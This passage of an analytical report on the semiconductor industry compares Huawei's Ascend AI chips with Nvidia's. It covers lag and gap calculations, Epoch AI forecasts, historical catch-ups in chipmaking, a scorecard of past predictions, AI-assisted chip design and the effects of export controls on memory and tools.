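| 4 years | 3.8 | 6.6 | 16 |
| 5 years | 5.4 | 10.5 | 32 |

The gap can therefore grow even if a follower's lag stays the same, because the leader may speed up. The formula also explains why two people can quote very different gaps for the same chips if they use different measures. According to figures collected by Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia's best chip reached 0.31 petaflops at 16-bit precision in 2020 and 2.25 in 2024, a rise of about 64% a year. At that rate, a four-year lag is a sevenfold gap. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's best chips grew by only 37% a year between 2017 and 2024, so by that measure a four-year lag is a 3.5-fold gap.

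To catch up, the follower has to improve faster than the leader. If it improves by a factor f every year, the time it needs is

years to parity = ln(gap) / ln(f / g)

Huawei promises to double its chips' computing power with each annual generation. If it does and Nvidia keeps improving by 64% a year, Huawei would need about 14 years to close a 17.5-fold gap and about 7 to close a 4.4-fold gap. If Nvidia also doubles every year, Huawei never catches up.

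### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, while the gap in arithmetic per chip grows from about 7 times to about 17.5 times by 2027. Both can be true because the gap depends on how much Nvidia improved during the years Huawei is behind. Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, its fastest format. Nvidia's H100 did the same in 2022 with 8-bit numbers, its fastest format, and Nvidia's new Rubin chip does about 35. On this comparison, Huawei is four years behind, and Nvidia's performance grew 17.5 times in those four years. That averages slightly more than a doubling every year, much faster than Nvidia's earlier growth, partly because Nvidia added hardware for 4-bit arithmetic.

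The gap also changes abruptly whenever either company launches a chip. Epoch AI made its forecast before Huawei brought the 960 forward in September 2026. The next table uses the new dates and assumes that the 960PR is as fast as Shilov reported.

| Period | Nvidia's fastest chip | Huawei's fastest chip | Gap at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | B300, 13.5 petaflops | 950PR, 2 petaflops | 6.8 |
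| End of 2026 | Rubin, 35 | Ascend 950, 2 | 17.5 |
| From the first quarter of 2027 | Rubin, 35 | 960DT, 4 | 8.8 |
| From the third quarter of 2027 | Rubin, 35 | 960PR, about 8 | 4.4 |

Under the old plan, the 960 would have arrived late in 2027, and the gap of 17.5 would have lasted most of the year. It should now last a few months. A comparison can therefore make Huawei look weak or strong depending on the quarter chosen.

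The lag is steadier, but it depends on which feature of the chip one compares.

| Measure | Huawei's chip | Nvidia chip that it roughly matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 910B, 2022 | A100, 2020 | 2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 950DT, late 2026 | H100, late 2022 | 4 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 960DT, planned for early 2027 | B200, late 2024 | Just over 2 years |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 960PR, planned for the third quarter of 2027 | B200, late 2024 | Just under 3 years |
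| 8-bit arithmetic | 960DT, planned for early 2027 | H100, late 2022 | Just over 4 years |

Epoch AI had expected Huawei to come close to the B200's arithmetic speed only with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, four years after Nvidia. If the 960PR appears on time and at the reported speed, Huawei will get there more than a year sooner. The lag would then be slightly below Epoch AI's range at 4 bits, but still more than four years at 8 bits, which matters more for training.

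The planned dates overstate Huawei's progress in two ways. First, a chip can launch before customers can buy a system that uses it. *华为全联接大会*, a Chinese report on Huawei's annual conference (董, 2026), gives the third quarter of 2027 for the air-cooled version of the SuperPoD that uses the 960, and the fourth quarter for the liquid-cooled version. Huawei's 2025 plan had promised that system for the fourth quarter, so the company has brought it forward by about three months, compared with nine for the 960DT. Second, the 960DT's planned bandwidth depends on memory that Huawei may not have, since it is asking customers to bring their own.

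Huawei did not lag behind Nvidia in 2019, when TSMC made its chips. Biren, a Chinese start-up, came close to matching Nvidia in 2022 with the BR100, which was rated at 1.02 petaflops at 16-bit precision against 0.99 for Nvidia's H100, though it had half the memory bandwidth. TSMC was to manufacture the BR100, but the American rules of October 2022 disrupted that plan, and Biren never sold the chip in large numbers. Most of today's lag in arithmetic performance has therefore developed since Chinese designers lost access to TSMC. This suggests that manufacturing is a major cause, but another may be that Nvidia has had the largest AI companies as customers throughout.

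### Earlier catch-ups in the chip industry

Four companies or groups of companies have fully or partly caught up in chipmaking and are worth comparing with Huawei and SMIC.

| Follower | Position at the start | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese memory makers | Behind American firms in the mid-1970s | Most of the world market for 64-kilobit memory by about 1982 |
| Samsung | About four years behind in 64-kilobit memory, 1983 to 1984 | First 64-megabit memory, 1992 |
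| TSMC | About three years behind Intel with its 16 nm process, 2015 | Ahead of Intel with its 7 nm process, 2018 |
| SMIC | More than four years behind TSMC at 14 nm, late 2019 | 7 nm-class chips by 2021, in Huawei's phones by 2023 |

Supporters of government programmes often cite Japan. From 1976 to 1980 five rivals (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) shared research on very-large-scale integration, or VLSI, which means packing many more circuits onto a chip. The government paid about 40% of the cost of around 70 billion yen. The companies worked together on common problems, such as lithography and the quality of silicon crystals, and designed their memory chips separately. By about 1982 Japanese companies held roughly 70% of the market for 64-kilobit memory. They had also spent a great deal of their own money, so the programme doesn't fully explain their success.

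At first, the Japanese companies could buy American machines, including those of GCA, which launched the first commercially successful stepper (a lithography machine that prints a wafer one small area at a time) in 1978. Nikon sold its own version two years later, and by the late 1980s Nikon and Canon led the lithography market. Chinese toolmakers are trying to do the same today, but the Shenzhen laboratory works from parts of older ASML machines, whereas Nikon could examine the best machine in the world at the time.

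Samsung started about four years behind in 64-kilobit memory, was about six months behind by the 4-megabit generation in 1988, and took the lead in 1992. It gained a little under six months a year. Samsung lost money for several of those years, and its parent group kept funding it. If Huawei gained at the same rate from a four-year lag, it would catch up around 2035.

That would be a good result for Huawei, because it lacks several advantages that Samsung had. Toolmakers in the United States and Japan sold Samsung whatever it could afford. Micron supplied its first design, and Samsung ran a research centre in Silicon Valley. Samsung sold most of its memory abroad, where a 1986 trade agreement between Washington and Tokyo had pushed up the price of its Japanese rivals' chips. Catching up is also easier in memory than in AI accelerators, because a customer can replace one company's memory with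 another's of the same standard without rewriting any software.

TSMC passed Intel partly because of delays to Intel's 10 nm process, which was about as dense as TSMC's later 7 nm one. Intel planned the process for 2016 and tried to make it with repeated DUV exposures, but reached volume production only in 2019. TSMC also used DUV for its first 7 nm chips, but it aimed for slightly less demanding dimensions and had Apple's huge orders to practise on. It moved on to EUV within about a year. Nvidia or TSMC could have a similar setback to Intel's. Intel's delay is also a warning for SMIC, which is pushing DUV further than Intel did and has no EUV machine to move on to.

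SMIC's own record is the most relevant. Liang Mong-song's team took it from 14 nm to 7 nm quickly, but its lag behind TSMC hardly changed. SMIC was more than four years behind at 14 nm. At 7 nm it was three years behind counting from the first small chips, or five counting from phone processors. Its N+3 process, about as dense as the TSMC process that entered production at the end of 2020, reached phones about five years later. SMIC has kept up with TSMC's pace without EUV, which many people thought it couldn't do.

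Access to tools doesn't guarantee success. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry owned by an Abu Dhabi fund, could buy any machine on the market and had already installed EUV machines when it gave up on 7 nm in 2018. It judged that it would never earn the money back. Huawei and SMIC are less constrained by this, because the Chinese government will accept losses and American rules keep most of the competition out of the Chinese market.

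### Forecasts and how they turned out

Forecasts about China's chips often confuse the quality of the chips with the number that will be made, and they come from people with something to gain. In April 2025, while asking the US government to relax its rules on AI chip exports, Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang told reporters in Washington that "China is right behind us. We're very, very close", according to King and Hordern (2025), in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*. Two months later Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the People's Daily that Americans exaggerated his company's achievements and that its single chips were a generation behind. Huawei presented its official plan at a conference that September, and Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025) summarises it.

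The table puts these beside other forecasts, with the position in December 2026.

| Date | Who | Forecast or claim | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Christophe Fouquet, head of ASML | Without EUV, China will be 10 to 15 years behind | Undecided |
| April 2025 | Jensen Huang | China is very close behind | Nvidia's best chip then did three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as Huawei's |
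| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | China is about two years behind in chip design | Fair for Huawei's chips of the time, too low for the 950 |
| June 2025 | Ren Zhengfei | Huawei's single chips are one generation behind | Nearly right then; the 950 is closest to the H100, two generations before Rubin |
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | China will make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Far too low |
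| July 2025 | Blablová and Rahman | China will stay at least one generation behind for the next few years | Right so far |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Huawei will make 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | Almost exactly right |
| September 2025 | Huawei | 950PR in early 2026, 960 in late 2027, 970 in late 2028 | First chip on time, first 960 now due early |
| December 2025 | People close to the Shenzhen EUV project | Working chips around 2030, against a government target of 2028 | Prototype, no reported chip |
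| Mid-2026 | Epoch AI | Lag of three to four years until at least 2030; advanced Chinese lithography only after 2030 | Too early to judge |
| 2026 | South Korean experts | No viable Chinese EUV machine within ten years | Too early to judge |
| September 2026 | Huawei | 960DT in early 2027, 970 in 2028, 980 in 2029, doubling each time | Too early to judge |
| October 2026 | Langdao Silex | EUV light source on sale in three to five years | Too early to judge |

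The forecasts of quantity were the furthest off. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is four times the Commerce Department's figure for the whole country and twice Huawei's reported target of 400,000, which Blablová and Rahman thought the company might miss. McGuire's figure of 800,000, which he meant as a generous upper limit, was about right.

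Most of these low estimates were probably based on what Chinese factories could make, but Huawei's output in 2025 depended heavily on dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The Commerce Department's estimate may have been much closer if it meant only chips with Chinese-made parts, but customers also received the chips with foreign parts. Forecasters in 2026 face the same problem with smuggled memory.

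Forecasts of the lag have been more accurate, though most of their errors have overestimated China's progress. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman calculated that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by 24% a year since 2017, against 13% for other countries' chips. They suggested that the next generation might bring parity if this continued, but warned that the controls on high-bandwidth memory could prevent it. The gap instead widened in the next generation, as Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C, and Nvidia's Rubin has 5.5 times that of Huawei's 950DT.

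Huawei has mostly kept to its announced dates. It promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, and the chip was in mass production by then. But Huawei sets its own targets and can choose ones it expects to meet. Its most ambitious promise, mentioned in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, was a cluster of almost a million Ascend 960s in 2027. That would take as many chips as two thirds of Huawei's estimated output in 2026.

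Estimates for EUV disagree by more than a decade, partly because they refer to different events. A first working chip, a machine that a factory would buy and a Chinese equivalent of ASML's current model could easily be five years apart. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV machines didn't reach customers in large numbers until 2019. The Shenzhen team should need less than 18 years, since it knows the method works and has engineers who have already solved many of the problems. Even so, getting from a prototype in 2025 to production in 2030 would take less than a third of the time ASML needed.

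### Faster chips from the same factories

Huawei's leaders believe that better architecture can make up for a weaker process. "We are closing the gap by innovating chip architectures," Guo Ping, chair of the company's supervisory board, told new employees in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. He gave the example of Apple, which he said did not start as a leader in processors and became one by redesigning its architecture and software. But Apple also had its chips made on some of the best processes available, first by Samsung and then by TSMC, and it often had the first use of a new one.

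In the same report, a Morgan Stanley analyst says the "effective gap" is narrowing because of better packaging, optical networks and joint development of hardware and software. This is plausible for whole systems, where Huawei already competes well. The effective gap is harder to measure than the gap in arithmetic performance, and nobody has tracked it over time.

Stacked logic, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, could eventually shorten the lag in transistor density. Epoch AI thinks it could let Huawei keep up with TSMC's single-layer density through 2030. But the first folded Ascend isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia's own stacked chip, Feynman. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have nearly four times the transistor density of the Ascend chips available at the time, while Nvidia's chips today have about twice the density of Ascend chips.

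The lag could also shrink because Nvidia slows down. Rubin Ultra, its next big chip, was due in 2027, but the systems with the densest racks have reportedly slipped to 2028. Epoch AI's central guess is that Rubin Ultra will do 38 petaflops at 4 bits, hardly more than Rubin's 35. Memory has become so scarce and expensive that Nvidia is considering versions with as little as 192 GB, instead of the 1 TB it originally planned. If Nvidia's fastest chip barely improved for two years while Huawei doubled the speed of its own twice, the gap would fall by a factor of almost four. But Nvidia's Feynman chip is also due in 2028 and would probably widen the gap again.

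### AI systems that design chips

Designers have used AI on single steps of chip design for several years. Google's AlphaChip, published in 2021, decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, and Google has used it for several generations of its own accelerators. Researchers have disputed how much better it is than ordinary layout software. In 2025, another Google system, AlphaEvolve, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and the company built the simpler circuit into an upcoming accelerator.

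When a company moves to a new manufacturing process, engineers have to redraw thousands of standard cells. Huawei has had to redo this sort of work each time SMIC introduced a process. Nvidia's NVCell automates this step. In 2022 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that it had taken about ten people most of a year and that a couple of GPUs could now do it in a few days. The system got 92% of the cells right without help.

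The systems of 2026 cover more steps at once. In February Cadence launched an AI agent that writes the code describing a chip and then tests it. Testing is usually the most time-consuming part of a design team's work, and Cadence said the agent raised productivity by up to ten times. In March the start-up Verkor described an agent that turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout for a small RISC-V processor in 12 hours. The agent wrote the code, tested it, fixed the errors and ran the layout software. The layout was for a 7 nm teaching process that no factory runs, and a modern accelerator is thousands of times larger than this processor.

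It is unclear whether automation helps the follower more than the leader. It saves the most work for companies short of experienced engineers and good software, and Huawei has lost legal access to the American suppliers' newest tools. But Nvidia has better AI models, more computing power to run them on and direct help from Cadence and Synopsys.

Suppose instead that AI speeds up both companies equally. If Huawei is two generations behind, and each generation takes two years and is four times as fast as the last, Huawei lags by four years and the leader's chips are 16 times as fast. If AI cuts the time for a generation to one year, the lag falls to two years, but the leader's chips are still 16 times as fast because Huawei is still two generations behind. Chinese officials could truthfully say the lag had halved, even though Chinese AI companies' chips would be as far behind in performance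 as before.

None of these systems makes wafers, so a shorter design time saves little if a wafer takes eight months to become a finished Ascend, as JP Morgan's analysts estimate. AI can also help factories, for example by looking for patterns in measurements that explain a fall in yield. But it learns from wafers a factory has already run, and TSMC has run far more than SMIC.

### Running out of memory and losing the toolmakers

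When Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory runs out, its lag in quantity may grow even if its chips improve. Nvidia's output probably passed a million H100-equivalents a year around 2023. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in 2026 is 880,000, which puts it about three years behind in quantity, similar to its lag in performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about one million in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which would put it five years behind. The 2028 forecast leaves out chips that use ordinary memory, such as the 950PR. If Huawei keeps making those in large numbers, the lag will grow less.

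Tighter rules on tools would act more slowly. If the MATCH Act stops ASML's engineers from servicing machines in China, SMIC's machines will break down more often and print less accurately as parts wear out. This would hurt SMIC's capacity first and widen its lag in process technology later, because engineers need spare machine time to develop N+4. Chinese toolmakers expect to make about 20 immersion DUV machines in 2027, too few to replace the ones that SMIC and other chipmakers already have.

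Washington could also restrict the tools for stacking chip layers. Export rules don't cover most of the machines Huawei needs to join two layers. According to Epoch AI's list, they do cover the equipment that fills the tiny vertical connections with copper, and some of the equipment that etches them. Huawei needs these connections most when it goes beyond two layers, which Epoch AI thinks it must do to reach its 2031 density target. The leading bonding machines come from the Netherlands and Austria, so the United States would again need its allies.

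A 2024 ban on bonding machines might have stopped Huawei. Chinese factories have since bought many of them, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura showed its own in March 2026. Huawei also has until 2030 to get bonding working on an Ascend chip. A ban in 2027 would probably set that schedule back a year or two, and Naura would get its first large orders.
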